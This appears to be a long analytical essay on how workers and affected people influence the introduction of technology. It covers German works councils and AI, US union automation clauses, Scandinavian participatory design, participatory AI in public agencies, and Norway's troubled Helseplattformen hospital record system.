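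Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics. In many of the countries studied, representatives have only a right to be informed and consulted, so the result does not show how a right of consent affects adoption. But it is evidence against the idea that employee representatives generally keep such technologies out.

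Both studies have trouble establishing cause and effect, because employees do not elect works councils at random. They may elect one because the company is large or old, or because management has just announced something alarming, and any of these could also affect the company's technology. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the research with stronger causal evidence and finds that employee representation has no effect, or small positive effects, on firms and workers. One explanation it gives is that most codetermination laws give employees little authority. The review covers seats on company boards as well as works councils, so it may average a few strong rights with many weak ones.

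Norwegian unions have no general right of consent. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares call centres in Norway and Germany. In both countries, employee representatives negotiated limits on algorithmic management, which is the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess people's work. Data protection rules helped them, as did labour law. A strong union with a co-operative employer can apparently get much of what a German council gets. But the study covers only a few workplaces with well-organised representatives, and the German right matters most where the employer would rather not negotiate.

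The employers' complaint depends largely on how many months the consent requirement adds to an ordinary software project, and there seems to be no good estimate of that.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

The works council lost one of the first German court cases about generative AI at work. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools for work through private accounts at their own expense, and published guidelines on the intranet. The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary order banning the tools and removing the guidelines.

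The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to Bird & Bird, another law firm, it saw no risk that the employer would use the tool to monitor employees, because they used it voluntarily and only through a web browser. The blog Employment Law Worldview reports that the court also rejected the council's claims under number 1 of the list, on employees' conduct, and number 7, on health protection.

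The decision fits the older case law better than it may seem to. A chatbot provider stores what people type, which would make the tool suitable for monitoring if the employer could read it, but the employer cannot read what employees type into private accounts. But the decision gives employers an odd incentive to avoid company accounts. A company that buys licences, sets up company accounts and keeps the logs under its own control is likely to need the council's consent. It doesn't need consent if it leaves employees to pay for their own accounts, although its internal information then goes to a provider it may have no contract with. For a maker of medical devices, private accounts are probably riskier than company accounts.

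The ruling is narrow. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) ties it to cases where the employer provides no AI itself and nobody has to use the tool. It also came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings and does not bind other courts. Since then, AI has moved into the software that companies provide, where an AI agent may open files, send messages and complete tasks under an employee's login. Such a system leaves a detailed record of the employee's working day in the employer's systems, so it clearly falls under number 6.

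Covington therefore advises employers to expect co-determination under section 87 in AI projects generally, including over rules on how employees should use the tools. Other consent rights depend on what the system does. Under section 95 the council must approve guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and the Act now makes clear that this applies even when AI helps to draft them. A program that filters employees for redundancy could therefore need approval under section 95, but an assistant that summarises documents would not.

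Courts have also limited the rights a council gains by consenting. Cedar News' *German Court Limits Works Councils' Digital Access to Working Time Data* (2026) describes a decision, reported in November, about a time-recording system. The court accepted that the council had a right of co-determination over the system's introduction and use, but not over every question connected with it.

### The 2026 dispute over speed

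In its February 2026 newsletter *KI in der Arbeitswelt*, the DGB, Germany's main trade union confederation, called for stronger rights through new and clear rules on AI, including on co-determination. It also conceded that reliable studies of how AI affects employees and the quality of their work were rare.

The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats was more concerned with delay. In its programme of 2 July, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), it promised to let companies introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, in line with the works council's co-determination rights. It asked unions and employers to propose by mid-October how to do this, perhaps by amending the Works Constitution Act.

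A faster procedure would leave the council with the same legal right but less bargaining power. In the invented example, with a three-month wait for the committee, the company redesigns the system if the council has more than a one-in-four chance of winning. With a one-month wait, which would cost only 5, the company would redesign it only if that chance was above three in four. A union might reasonably ask for something in return for a faster procedure, such as earlier information or a wider right over job content. An employer could reply that the lost power came from delay, which was never meant to give the council leverage.

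CMS was disappointed that the programme contained no concrete amendment, and named some that the coalition could have proposed, including simpler framework agreements, trial periods and faster conciliation for IT updates. A framework agreement would suit software that changes every few weeks. The two sides agree once on which data the employer may use, and an update needs new talks only if it goes beyond that.

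Employers asked for more in September. They wanted to limit works councils' participation in certain cases as well as speed it up, so that they could act more freely in crises and reorganisations, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), a news agency report. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. By December the two sides had a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but had failed to agree on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). (The BDA is the employers' confederation.)

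One union-side proposal might reduce the delay without weakening the councils. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute linked to the unions, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards above the company level will soon be indispensable. At present, each company's council has to work out for itself what a product records and who can see the data, even when other companies use the same product. A shared assessment could answer these questions once, much as the Swedish TCO label did for computer screens, and leave each council to negotiate only the issues specific to its workplace.

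IG Metall also faced the problem as an employer of about 2,500 people. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, a magazine case study, describes how its staff first tried AI tools together under protected conditions. The trials became the basis for binding agreements, which are meant to allow more use of AI while ruling it out in some cases. A union is an unusually willing employer in such matters, so the case does not show how a reluctant one would behave, but it suggests that staff who have tried a tool can negotiate about particular uses instead of the whole technology.

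### Contracts that limit automation

American employees have no works councils, so a union that wants a say over technology has to win it in a contract. Two groups of workers with very different jobs won one after going on strike.

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Its members returned to work with a pay deal, leaving automation for further talks. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until 30 September 2030 and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only with agreed protections for staffing.

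For full automation, this is close to an absolute veto for the life of the contract. No committee can weigh the benefit of a driverless terminal to the port against the harm to dockworkers, and employers can build such a terminal only if the union changes its mind. The employers agreed partly because they had signed such a ban before and a new strike would have cost them heavily. The contract also covers ports along both coasts, so a terminal operator who gives up automation does not lose cargo to an automated competitor at another port on the same coast. Shippers and their customers, who may pay for slower ports, had no part in the negotiations.

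The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. The contract that ended the strike ran until 1 May 2026. Unlike the dockworkers' ban, its AI rules left studios free to generate scripts with AI. But the output did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce the credit or pay of a writer it hired to rework the script. A studio could not require a writer to use AI, and had to disclose whether material it gave a writer came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

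These rules gave each writer a right to refuse the tool and removed much of the studio's financial reason for replacing the writer with it. In the terms of the invented example, the guild lowered the value of the original design instead of delaying it. This has an advantage over a veto, because nobody has to approve each new version of the software. But it works only as long as studios still need writers, because if no writer works on a script, there is nobody to pay or credit.

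Both contracts bind only the companies that signed them. A screenwriter may refuse to use a chatbot, but its developer is not a party to the contract and may have trained it on the writer's earlier scripts. The guild could not reach an agreement with the studios about training in 2023, and it reserved the right to argue later that using writers' work for this purpose was unlawful.

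## When participation became ritual

By 1992 Norwegian unions had worked with data agreements for 17 years, and Swedish unions with the Joint Regulation Act for 15. That year Kraft and Bansler, an American sociologist and a Danish computer scientist, concluded that the Scandinavian researchers' union strategy, the collective resource approach, had not affected daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces in any major way, and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted it.

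Kraft and Bansler drew on their own studies of the introduction of new technology in Denmark and on the work of other researchers. Stranddorf's 1989 doctoral thesis combined a review of the Scandinavian literature with new case studies and found that attempts to follow the strategy had met with little success so far. Managers planned with knowledge and money that unions did not have. Employees who tried to organise around technology ran into conflicts among themselves and a lack of interest. The big research projects had helped develop the strategy, but they used so many resources that it spread poorly to other workplaces.

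The Danish studies by Clausen and Langaa Jensen and by Clausen and Lorentzen had similar findings. Clausen and Lorentzen add that local unions, which could do little to save jobs, came to feel powerless about technology in general.

Kraft and Bansler cite no survey of how many workplaces had tried the strategy or how often it changed a system, so their verdict on all of Scandinavia goes beyond their evidence. The studies are more convincing on the narrower question of how employees with rights to information and representation could end up changing so little, and most of the causes do not require an employer to act in bad faith.

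### How a right to be heard loses its effect

Managers usually brought employees in after making the important decisions. Suppose a hospital is buying a system to direct its porters and would pay up to 20 units to remove a feature the porters object to. While the hospital is still comparing suppliers, a system without the feature costs 10 units more, so it agrees to the porters' request. Once it has signed a contract, converted its records and trained its staff, the same change costs 60 units, so it refuses, even though the porters' argument is as good as before and the managers may be just as willing to listen.

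The porters could avoid this by objecting early, but a purchase spread over several steps has no clear decision point. An objection seems premature before there is a system to object to, and it comes too late once only one offer remains. The minutes can still truthfully record that management consulted the porters throughout.

A seat in management's project group can make the porters' position worse. Management often chooses the members, who may not represent the union. Members who do represent it are likely to become what Kraft and Bansler call "hostages". They sit with specialists who have worked on the project for months, and they can seldom show on the spot that a proposal is bad. If they say nothing, the group's report goes out in their name too, and the union will find it hard to reject a system that its own representatives helped to plan. The collective resource approach therefore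 advised unions to join such groups only if they also set up their own in parallel. In Örebro the union did this only after its representatives had sat in management's groups for two years.

Local unions had little time to run parallel groups. According to Clausen and Langaa Jensen, officials struggled to fit technology into the union's usual work and gave it a low priority. Wage talks have a date and a result that members can see in their pay, while months spent reading system descriptions may produce nothing. The few enthusiasts who worked on technology anyway had little lasting effect.

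Because workers cannot strike while a contract runs, management can ignore the porters without risking a strike. Kraft and Bansler explain that under the main Scandinavian agreements, workers could formally object to a new system if it broke the collective agreement or threatened what one agreement calls "health, safety and honor". If talks in the joint committee failed, either side could ask for outside mediation. But many complaints about computers fit neither ground. The agreement may well allow a system that makes a porter's job duller or takes away the choice of route. The committee can discuss such a complaint, but if management does nothing, the porters have no breach to point to.

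The remaining cause lay in the unions' own national organisations. Denmark's union confederation, LO, had 1.4 million members, and its agreements with the employers' federation set the pattern for almost the whole private sector. National officials had few legal means of stopping a new system, so they relied on good relations with employers to influence technology informally. A local union that hired its own experts and confronted management could damage those relations, and Clausen and Langaa Jensen report that large parts of the union movement feared this. Central officials therefore had reason to withhold the support that local unions needed for this strategy.

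Kraft and Bansler had also written that the national organisations cut their funding once they saw that they were paying for challenges to their own system. Bansler and Kraft (1994), in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, admitted that this was wrong, because governments had paid for the early projects. But interviews Bansler recorded in 1985 show how much the money depended on the unions' political weight. Kyng recalled that Denmark's Council of Technology disliked the application for the DUE project, but paid after people from LO let the council know unofficially that its membership would otherwise change. In Norway, according to Nygaard, the research council heard that many members of parliament would want to know the reasons for a refusal.

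Ehn's interview supports the broader claim that the national unions became less enthusiastic. He said that by the end of DEMOS the Swedish LO had changed its policy and begun to criticise the researchers, so its support for UTOPIA was lukewarm.

### The replies

Two years after the original paper, Kyng (1994), in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism*, objected that Kraft and Bansler had misrepresented the researchers. According to Bansler and Kraft, Kyng treated their findings as personal opinion and insisted that the researchers had always known the limits of their strategy. As proof, he quoted a 1987 admission that a local union "cannot really compete with management", even if it does its best.

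Bansler and Kraft answered that the findings came largely from Danish researchers whom their paper had cited. They called the 1987 passage "a ritualistic disclaimer" because it followed a sentence describing the strategy as workable and most useful. They also pointed out that the passage appeared years after the researchers had toured American universities and union halls with a much more cheerful account.

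Kyng describes the achievements more fully in his 1995 thesis. He writes that the projects taught unions to treat production technology as a possible source of conflict with employers, and that technology agreements and courses for shop stewards followed. The graphic workers' unions had 70,000 copies of UTOPIA's final report printed. Kyng also concedes that UTOPIA's strategy of giving local unions alternative systems to choose from "basically failed in the implementation phase", and that the idea of independent investigation followed by negotiation had almost disappeared from research by then.

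The two sides therefore disagreed more about what counted as success than about the facts. Kyng counted changes in what unions knew and had the right to demand, while Kraft and Bansler asked whether working life had changed. Kraft and Bansler's question matters more to a worker facing a new system, though the courses and agreements may have helped in workplaces that no researcher visited.

Kyng himself later became more critical. In the thesis he described how unions had come to treat technology like wages or safety, as one more subject on which interests might conflict. In 2018, Bødker and Kyng wrote that computer issues had been "reduced to 'business as usual'" and that unions handled them without much attention to actual alternatives.

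In 1994, Bjerknes and Bratteteig agreed that participation had done little for democracy in working life as a whole, although it might have given some workers more control over their own jobs. They attributed this to the level at which people took part. The early union projects had combined local action with national rules, which they thought explained the projects' success. Later projects mostly kept to the ward or the office, while other people chose the networks and standards that limited what a local program could do.

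They also doubted that the old strategy still suited working life in the 1990s. It treated workers as one group with one interest, but by then many people had temporary or part-time contracts and many others had no job. A union that defines the subject of the talks also tends to take the existing division of work for granted, which does little for people outside it.

### From union power to design technique

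By the early 1990s researchers were writing mostly about how designers and users could work together, and much less about who had the power to decide. One reason, according to Kyng, is that in the mid-1980s he and his colleagues found it very difficult to involve workers in the design work itself, and he came to think that research most needed better techniques. Mock-ups and workshops were also easier to adopt in other countries than union rights, because a company anywhere could run them, while the Swedish Joint Regulation Act applied only in Sweden.

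In *Design at Work*, the 1991 book that made these techniques widely known, Joan Greenbaum and Kyng acknowledged that issues of democracy "have been swept to the side here". They suggested that strong unions might help participatory design only in part, because established unions can resist change. They also suggested that American business's interest in teamwork offered good conditions for it. Bansler and Kraft read this as a more or less final rejection of unions as the basis for participation.

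They worried about what American employers would do with the techniques. Unions represented only about 12 percent of private-sector workers in the United States, so in most workplaces the employer alone would decide what participation meant. Managers would pick the methods that raised output and combine them with close monitoring and group pay, under which colleagues press each other to work faster. Even at General Motors, whose workers had a union, the company set the agenda for a joint education programme.

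Bansler and Kraft also retell a case that Libby Bishop presented at a conference in Vienna. Employees of a Californian technology company had criticised management's personnel policies on its electronic bulletin board, and the managers had shut the board down. The Europeans in the audience asked where the works council had been, and the Americans asked, "what works council?"

Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe the same change as a move from politics to ethics. In the 1970s, system developers worked for the weaker side and tried to change the rules under which employers introduced computers. In the late 1980s, they were professionals who tried to treat users properly within a given project. This put a heavy responsibility on individual developers. A nurse or doctor who refuses to do something harmful can turn to a professional organisation, but a programmer who thought a project was harming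 its users had no comparable body to turn to.

Users may have lost less from the change than its critics feared. Kyng argued that users have more leverage in an ordinary development project with the Scandinavian techniques than without them. That is probably right, since a typographer at a mock-up can show designers things that no interview would reveal. But the techniques only improve what the designers know. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that if management refuses to adopt the result, the process becomes a pleasant experiment for participants and its democratic ideals become an illusion.

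By 2018 Bødker and Kyng thought participatory design had mostly given up on large questions. Many projects ended when the researchers left, having produced workshops and publications but no system that stayed in use. Researchers chose sympathetic communities and avoided conflicts with powerful opponents. They discussed politics mainly in terms of their own conduct towards participants. Users often lost interest, and Bødker and Kyng thought this was at least partly because the projects' goals did not matter enough to users.

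One of Bødker and Kyng's more hopeful examples is a health information project that the University of Oslo helped to build in South Africa. It began in 1994 in three Cape Town health districts and aimed to give clinics data they could use themselves as well as report upwards. South Africa adopted the software nationally in 1999, and other countries followed. The project lasted because health departments adopted the system and a permanent organisation maintained it. It shows that participatory work can spread without a union, although Bødker and Kyng do not report whether clinic staff could have refused the system.

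### Who made which decision

Tone Bratteteig and Ina Wagner examined this more exactly by revisiting their own projects from the 1980s onwards. As Bødker and Kyng summarise the argument, participation makes sense only when it is tied to decisions and to users' power to act on them. In the early projects, unions took part in decisions through the design work and sat on the steering committees, so users had backing when a decision went against them.

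This approach replaces the vague question of whether users participated with several that can be answered. In an invented example, a town buys a program that plans its home carers' daily rounds.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To plan the rounds by computer | The town's managers |
| To aim for the shortest driving time | The managers and the supplier |
| Whether clients keep the same carer | Nobody discussed it, but it follows from the aim |
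| The layout of the phone screen | The carers, in four workshops |
| The date on which daily use begins | The managers |

A report on this project could truthfully describe four workshops and a screen that the carers designed. But the list of decisions shows that they had no say in the program's aim, which was most likely to affect their work and their clients. Counting decisions is not enough, because the aim determines more than all the details of the screen combined.

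### Does participation produce better systems?

Managers and researchers often justify participation by its results, and many studies have tested whether systems do better when users take part. He and King (2008) combined dozens of studies in a meta-analysis and found a small to moderate benefit, which was larger for users' attitudes and behaviour than for productivity.

Such findings bear on the practical reasons for participation, that designers learn more and users resist less, but they provide little evidence about users' influence. People who have attended meetings may like a system better because it improved or because someone asked for their opinion, and a satisfaction score does not show which. Participation that changes nothing could therefore still look successful. An association between participation and a benefit also does not prove that participation caused it, since well-run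 organisations may be more likely both to involve users and to introduce systems competently.

The third reason that Bjerknes and Bratteteig give for participation is that people have a right to take part in decisions about their own work. This right does not depend on whether participation produces better systems. An employer who values participation only because it produces better systems can drop it whenever it seems too slow.

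### Participation in AI projects

Around 2020 many AI researchers began calling for the people affected by their systems to be involved. By 2022 they were arguing about what this meant. Birhane and colleagues distinguished participation that improves an algorithm's performance, participation that improves the design process, and participation in which a community explores its own questions. They found no agreed minimum standard for judging any of them.

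For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most projects consulted people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the key design decisions. The interviewees often wanted to give participants more power but said that limited time and money prevented it.

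One way to save both was to use proxies for the affected people, such as professionals who work with them or statistical models of their preferences. Some researchers had begun to use language models to generate the answers users might give. A good proxy may predict most of what people would say, but it cannot decide to reject the project, go to the newspapers or ask a question nobody expected.

Some methods limit people's choices even when they attend in person. Delgado and colleagues describe projects in which experts draw up a set of options and ask participants to rank them. Participants cannot use the ranking to reject the project unless "do not build this" is one of the options. The 80 papers probably make the field as a whole look more participatory than it is, because they come from researchers who cared enough about participation to claim it.

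Public agencies work under different pressures because they have to document what they did. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, published in October 2026, compares 22 documents about AI systems in three American places. Its central case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, staff of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used it to score the risk to a child when someone reports possible abuse or neglect.

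The county considered its preparations a model of responsible practice. It held an open procurement, commissioned an ethical review and organised six meetings about the project. In separate research in 2019, some affected families objected to the premise because the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The official documents do not show that the county received, considered or rejected this objection.

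No single official had to suppress the objection, because several earlier choices left no place for it:

1. The county sought "community" views from its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No family with a record in the system appears as a participant in any of the documents.
2. The meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data. Presenters explained that it used only data the county already held, which answered a question about privacy and left the one about poverty alone.
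3. The ethical review asked whether the tool predicted accurately. Its authors found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available. On that view, a family's complaint about poverty becomes a question about whether the data predict well.
4. The later evaluations measured accuracy and racial differences, so they could not register a complaint about the premise either.

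An independent study in 2022 found that the algorithm alone produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children in the rate at which the county took reports further. Hotline workers reduced the gap to 9 percent by considering each family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. Whatever the meetings achieved, these workers affected families directly because they could override the score.

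The two researchers call this pattern the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories before anyone speaks. The objections that would limit the agency most, above all the demand not to use a system, are the least likely to fit those categories. The argument is plausible, but documents can be incomplete. A family may have raised an objection that the minutes omit, and an official may have thought hard about one without writing anything down. The researchers also picked three contested American cases, which cannot show how common the pattern is.

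Detroit is harder to judge. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using facial recognition against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. One member explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted any tool that might bring justice. The two researchers think this explanation reduced a criticism of the whole system to a preference about public safety. But an elected council may weigh an argument and reject it, so losing the vote does not by itself make participation a ritual.

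The order of events is a better reason for doubt. The police had signed the contract in 2017 without public input or council approval, so the council was deciding whether to give up a system already in use. A 2021 ordinance now requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. It exempts emergencies, but the police define what counts as one.

Oakland, California, gave residents more say. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a citizens' privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission therefore has something close to a right to delay approval, while the elected council holds the veto over the police. The two researchers identify four conditions that made this arrangement stronger than the other cases: the power to refuse was in the law before any consultation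 began, the overseers were independent of the police, the police had to justify the technology, and they had to report on it every year.

Oakland's commission also faced a problem that Danish union branches had in the 1980s, when they had a right to information but too little time to use it. Oakland's law was stronger, but the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit claimed that the police and the city attorney had not given them documents they had asked for.

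### Signs that an outsider can check

A journalist, a regulator or a new employee can often tell whether participation influenced decisions or was only a ritual, even without having attended any meetings. Most of the evidence is in documents the organisation already has, or in its refusal to release them.

- *The dates.* Compare the day on which the organisation signed its main contract with the day on which it first met the affected users. If the contract came first, check what it would have cost to withdraw.
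- *The people.* Look at who attended and whom they could speak for. A meeting with service providers is useful, but it is not a meeting with the families they serve.
- *The question.* Find out who set the agenda, and whether "not at all" was a possible answer. An agenda with only the screen layout on it has already settled the rest.
- *The missing objections.* Read what the affected people published themselves, then look for the same points in the official record. A record that rejects an objection and gives reasons is better evidence of influence than one that leaves it out.
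- *The help.* Check whether participants had paid time, the documents they asked for and an adviser of their own choosing.
- *The exceptions.* See who decides what counts as an emergency or a minor change, since that person may be able to avoid the procedure altogether.
- *The price of a change.* Ask for one change that the organisation did not want and made anyway. Almost any project can list improvements that cost it nothing.

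High attendance and satisfied participants give an outsider little evidence that participation affects decisions. People may come because they expect to have influence, and they may enjoy a workshop whose results nobody uses. Falling attendance is a better sign that participation has become ritual, though people may also stay away because the work is dull or because they trust their representatives.

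The last sign in the list is the hardest to fake, but a project can lack it even when the participation was real. When planners and residents want the same thing, as they did over credit in Denver, good advice may change a plan without conflict. Several projects by the same organisation are therefore better evidence than one. If an organisation has consulted people on twenty systems over ten years and has never given up anything it wanted, those people are unlikely to have agreed with it every time.

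## A hospital record system that went live despite warnings: Helseplattformen in Norway

On 12 November 2022, St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim, the largest in central Norway, moved about 12,000 staff to a new patient record system called Helseplattformen ("the health platform"). These staff had most of the rights that Norwegian unions had won since the 1970s. Their shop stewards and safety representatives discussed the system with management, and some of their colleagues helped decide how it would work. The region was introducing the system in stages, and the hospital's board had judged one planned start unsafe and got it postponed. The system still went live with serious faults, some of which the city of Trondheim had already reported.

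Helseplattformen was a very large public purchase, not a participatory design project, so it shows what users' rights over a system achieve without a research team or a union campaign supporting them.

### One record and a chain of boards

A patient who leaves hospital for home nursing usually has one record at the hospital and another with the municipality. In 2012 Norway's government proposed a single record for every citizen. In 2016 the health ministry asked Helse Midt-Norge, the state-owned authority that runs the hospitals in two counties, to try this with hospitals, municipalities and family doctors. Helse Midt-Norge's *Notat vedr. representantforslag om å avvikle Helseplattformen* (2026) quotes the ministry's instruction, which describes the project as a regional trial programme.

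Helseplattformen was a trial only from the national point of view. In 2019 the regional health authority signed a contract with Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record systems. It planned to start at St. Olavs and in Trondheim municipality in November 2021 and at the region's other two hospital trusts in 2022. No result at St. Olavs would automatically have stopped the system from going live at the other two. Norway's other three health regions chose to develop their systems together in steps and to try out each new part before adopting it.

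Helseplattformen is also the name of the company that adapted, tested and ran Epic's standard system. The authority owns 60 percent of the company, and Trondheim and 33 other municipalities own the rest. The table draws mainly on an audit by Riksrevisjonen (2024), the Auditor General's office, which reports to parliament.

| Who | Part in the project | Could they stop a go-live? |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Owned the regional authority and lent it money | Yes, by instructing the authority |
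| Regional authority | Signed the contract, set budgets and start dates | Yes |
| Helseplattformen company | Adapted, tested and ran the system | It could move a date, as it did by a week in April 2022 |
| Hospital board | Answered for safe treatment and working conditions | No, it could only recommend a delay |
| Clinical experts | Chose how the system worked in their fields | No |
| Union and safety representatives | Discussed the plans with management | No, unless employees were in immediate danger |
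| Municipalities and family doctors | Decided whether to join | Only for themselves |

St. Olavs hospital was responsible for patient safety, but the authority appointed its board and set its start date. An owners' meeting, which worked by consensus, was the highest body for decisions about the system's design. St. Olavs had no seat there until June 2023, seven months after it started using the system.

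Staff had more influence over the details. Clinicians known as subject experts decided, rather than just advised on, how the system should work in their own fields. But Riksrevisjonen found that they made these decisions without enough co-ordination, that the levels above them left important questions open, and that the system became inconsistent and harder to use. The hospital trusts complained that the experts had received too little information to decide well. The company thought the clinicians had kept too much of their old way of working, and the authority thought everyone should have stayed closer to Epic's standard system.

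All three may be partly right. But a cardiologist who chose the headings for a heart examination had no say in whether or when the hospital should start using the system.

### Warnings before the contract

Stopping the project would have cost least before the contract was signed, and the main warnings at that stage came from other officials. The authority's board chose a single regional system in June 2015 without an outside review. Later that year two national health directorates concluded that a regional system would be worth less to society than a national one, and predicted that family doctors and municipalities would resist it. The authority itself rated the project's risk as very high but expected to control it with good planning.

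The ministry had leverage because the authority needed a loan. In 2017 the ministry demanded a study of the alternatives. The study compared only regional systems, but the ministry still approved the loan in 2019. By then the competition had shrunk from five suppliers to two, and one of those withdrew. The authority considered the implications of having a single bidder before signing the contract.

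Hospitals in Denmark and Finland had already had considerable trouble with Epic's system, and in 2018 Riksrevisjonen had written to the authority about a critical Danish audit. The authority did ask users in both countries about their experience, much as the DUE courses had taught Danish union branches to do, but its evaluators still rated Epic's usability entirely positively. According to the auditors, this happened because nobody on the purchasing team was competent to judge usability and the team did not bring in anyone who was.

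### The delay of April 2022

The first start date slipped from November 2021 to 30 April 2022. On 21 April the company's board moved it again, to 6 May. One unfinished part was access control, which determines who can open which records. The hospital, the company and the authority agreed that the hospital needed at least three weeks to prepare after receiving that part, so the earliest possible date was 13 May.

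The hospital's managers then asked the heads of all 21 clinics whether a start in mid-May would be safe. In their written answers, 15 clinics expected unsafe treatment of patients, 13 expected unsafe working conditions, and 17 expected at least one of the two, according to a paper for the hospital's board meeting on 27 April (St. Olavs hospital, 2022). Staff see fewer patients in the first weeks with a new record system because they are learning to use it and faults need fixing. A May start would have run into the summer, when temporary staff cover for people on holiday. Managers estimated that, in the best case, the average wait for newly referred patients would rise from 51 days to nearly 80.

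Management met the union representatives and the chief safety representative on 26 April. The board paper lists the minutes as an annex to follow, and its main text mentions the representatives' opinions only briefly. They shared management's worry about how hard people had been working since the pandemic, and the cost of a delay, at least 100 million kroner, had come up in the talks with them. That cost did not change the clinic heads' minds. The paper gives far more space to the clinic heads, who were managers, so their answers probably did most to persuade the board.

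According to the paper, only the authority's board, not the hospital's, could make the final decision to postpone the start, and a delay might have large contractual and financial consequences for others. The authority did postpone it, although the three organisations still disagreed about whether the system was finished and properly tested. If the authority had gone ahead against written statements from 17 clinics and a patient had come to harm that summer, it would have found it very hard to defend itself. The hospital therefore got a delay that it had no formal power to impose, as the union at Örebro had in the 1970s.

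The Örebro delay rested on the repair workers' objection to the principle of their system. At St. Olavs, managers told the clinics to assume that the technology worked, so the clinics wrote about waiting lists and summer staffing, and most of their reasons weakened once the summer was over. The board paper praised the project, described staff as eager to begin and proposed a start in mid-September. The draft decision called for a solid plan for training and testing, but did not state which test results would justify another delay.

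### What Trondheim had already found

Trondheim municipality began using the system before the hospital did. The municipality soon had trouble with electronic messages, found the system hard to use, and reported the faults to the company. A staged introduction should reveal such faults. Home nurses learn from these messages that a patient is being discharged and which medicines to give, and the hospital was about to send thousands of them.

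Nobody raised these faults as a risk with the people who would decide on the hospital's start, and the company had not fixed them by November. Everybody was reporting risks, but Riksrevisjonen explains that the authority's rule was to deal with each one at the lowest possible level, so a fault in Trondheim's messages counted as a matter for the company. The company was behind schedule and was still changing the system while it tested it. It ran fewer tests than planned, and its tests of messages were especially weak. In the spring it had maintained that it had corrected all the errors.

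The boards of the authority, the company and the hospital had received regular briefings on the main risks, including too little time for testing, unclear responsibilities and the possibility that family doctors would refuse to join. Most of these risks came true. The briefings were accurate but too general to force a decision. A board member who reads that testing time is short can ask for more effort and move on to the next item. A report that the hospital's discharge letters might not arrive would have led at least some members to ask whether to go live at all.

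The hospital stressed patient safety, while the company and its owners gave most weight to time and cost. The three organisations hardly ever considered their risk assessments together, and there was little trust between them. The postponement had also done some harm, because training had begun before the system was finished and many people had then waited months to use what they had learned.

After the system went live, some discharge summaries, referrals and other messages never arrived, and others arrived with parts missing. X-ray and scan results went without follow-up, and the medication functions worked badly. Staff kept finding new faults until January 2024. The hospital had expected to return to full operation after four weeks, but in September 2024 several professions still had considerable extra work. Staff reported 40 percent more incidents involving patients each month than in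 earlier years, although most did no serious harm. The national health supervisor received 43 alerts about serious incidents that the system may have contributed to.

In April 2023 the health supervisors concluded that the new system had raised the risk of failures in treatment, but the hospital kept using it while the company corrected the faults. The safety representative's right to stop dangerous work was of little use, since most of the danger was to patients rather than staff.

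### The next hospitals

The authority gave up its plan for the rest of the region in early 2023 because the company had to correct the faults at St. Olavs first. In December 2023 the hospital trust in Møre og Romsdal recommended postponing its own start again. Like St. Olavs, the trust could only make a recommendation, and it went live on 27 April 2024.

The start there went better, and Riksrevisjonen recorded fewer problems in the first months. The trust had learned from St. Olavs, the testing and training had improved, and it had analysed its risks as a whole. Part of the improvement would have come anyway, because the second hospital received a system that St. Olavs had spent 17 months debugging. Still, the better start suggests that St. Olavs might have had fewer problems if the authority had made it wait for Trondheim's faults to be fixed.

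Riksrevisjonen published its audit on 24 October 2024. It called the planning, organisation and introduction of the system "sterkt kritikkverdig" (strongly worthy of criticism), the most severe of its three grades. In its survey of April 2024, 84 percent of the hospital's doctors and 64 percent of its nurses thought the system made patient safety worse. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure harm. The hospital told the health supervisor in September 2024 that the risk to patients was back to its earlier level. The staff and the hospital could both be right, because staff were checking information by hand to make up for the system's weaknesses. In that case, patients were about as safe as before, but nurses and doctors had less time for them.

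The health minister, Jan Christian Vestre, replied that the auditors had examined the project at an early stage, when faults are expected, and that the launch in Møre og Romsdal showed that the important faults had been corrected. He accepted that planning had been weak and that usability had received too little attention. He also passed on the authority's claim that the extra incident reports did not concern serious events, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 alerts. Riksrevisjonen agreed that any new system needs corrections, but criticized the risk to patients and how long it had taken to reduce that risk.

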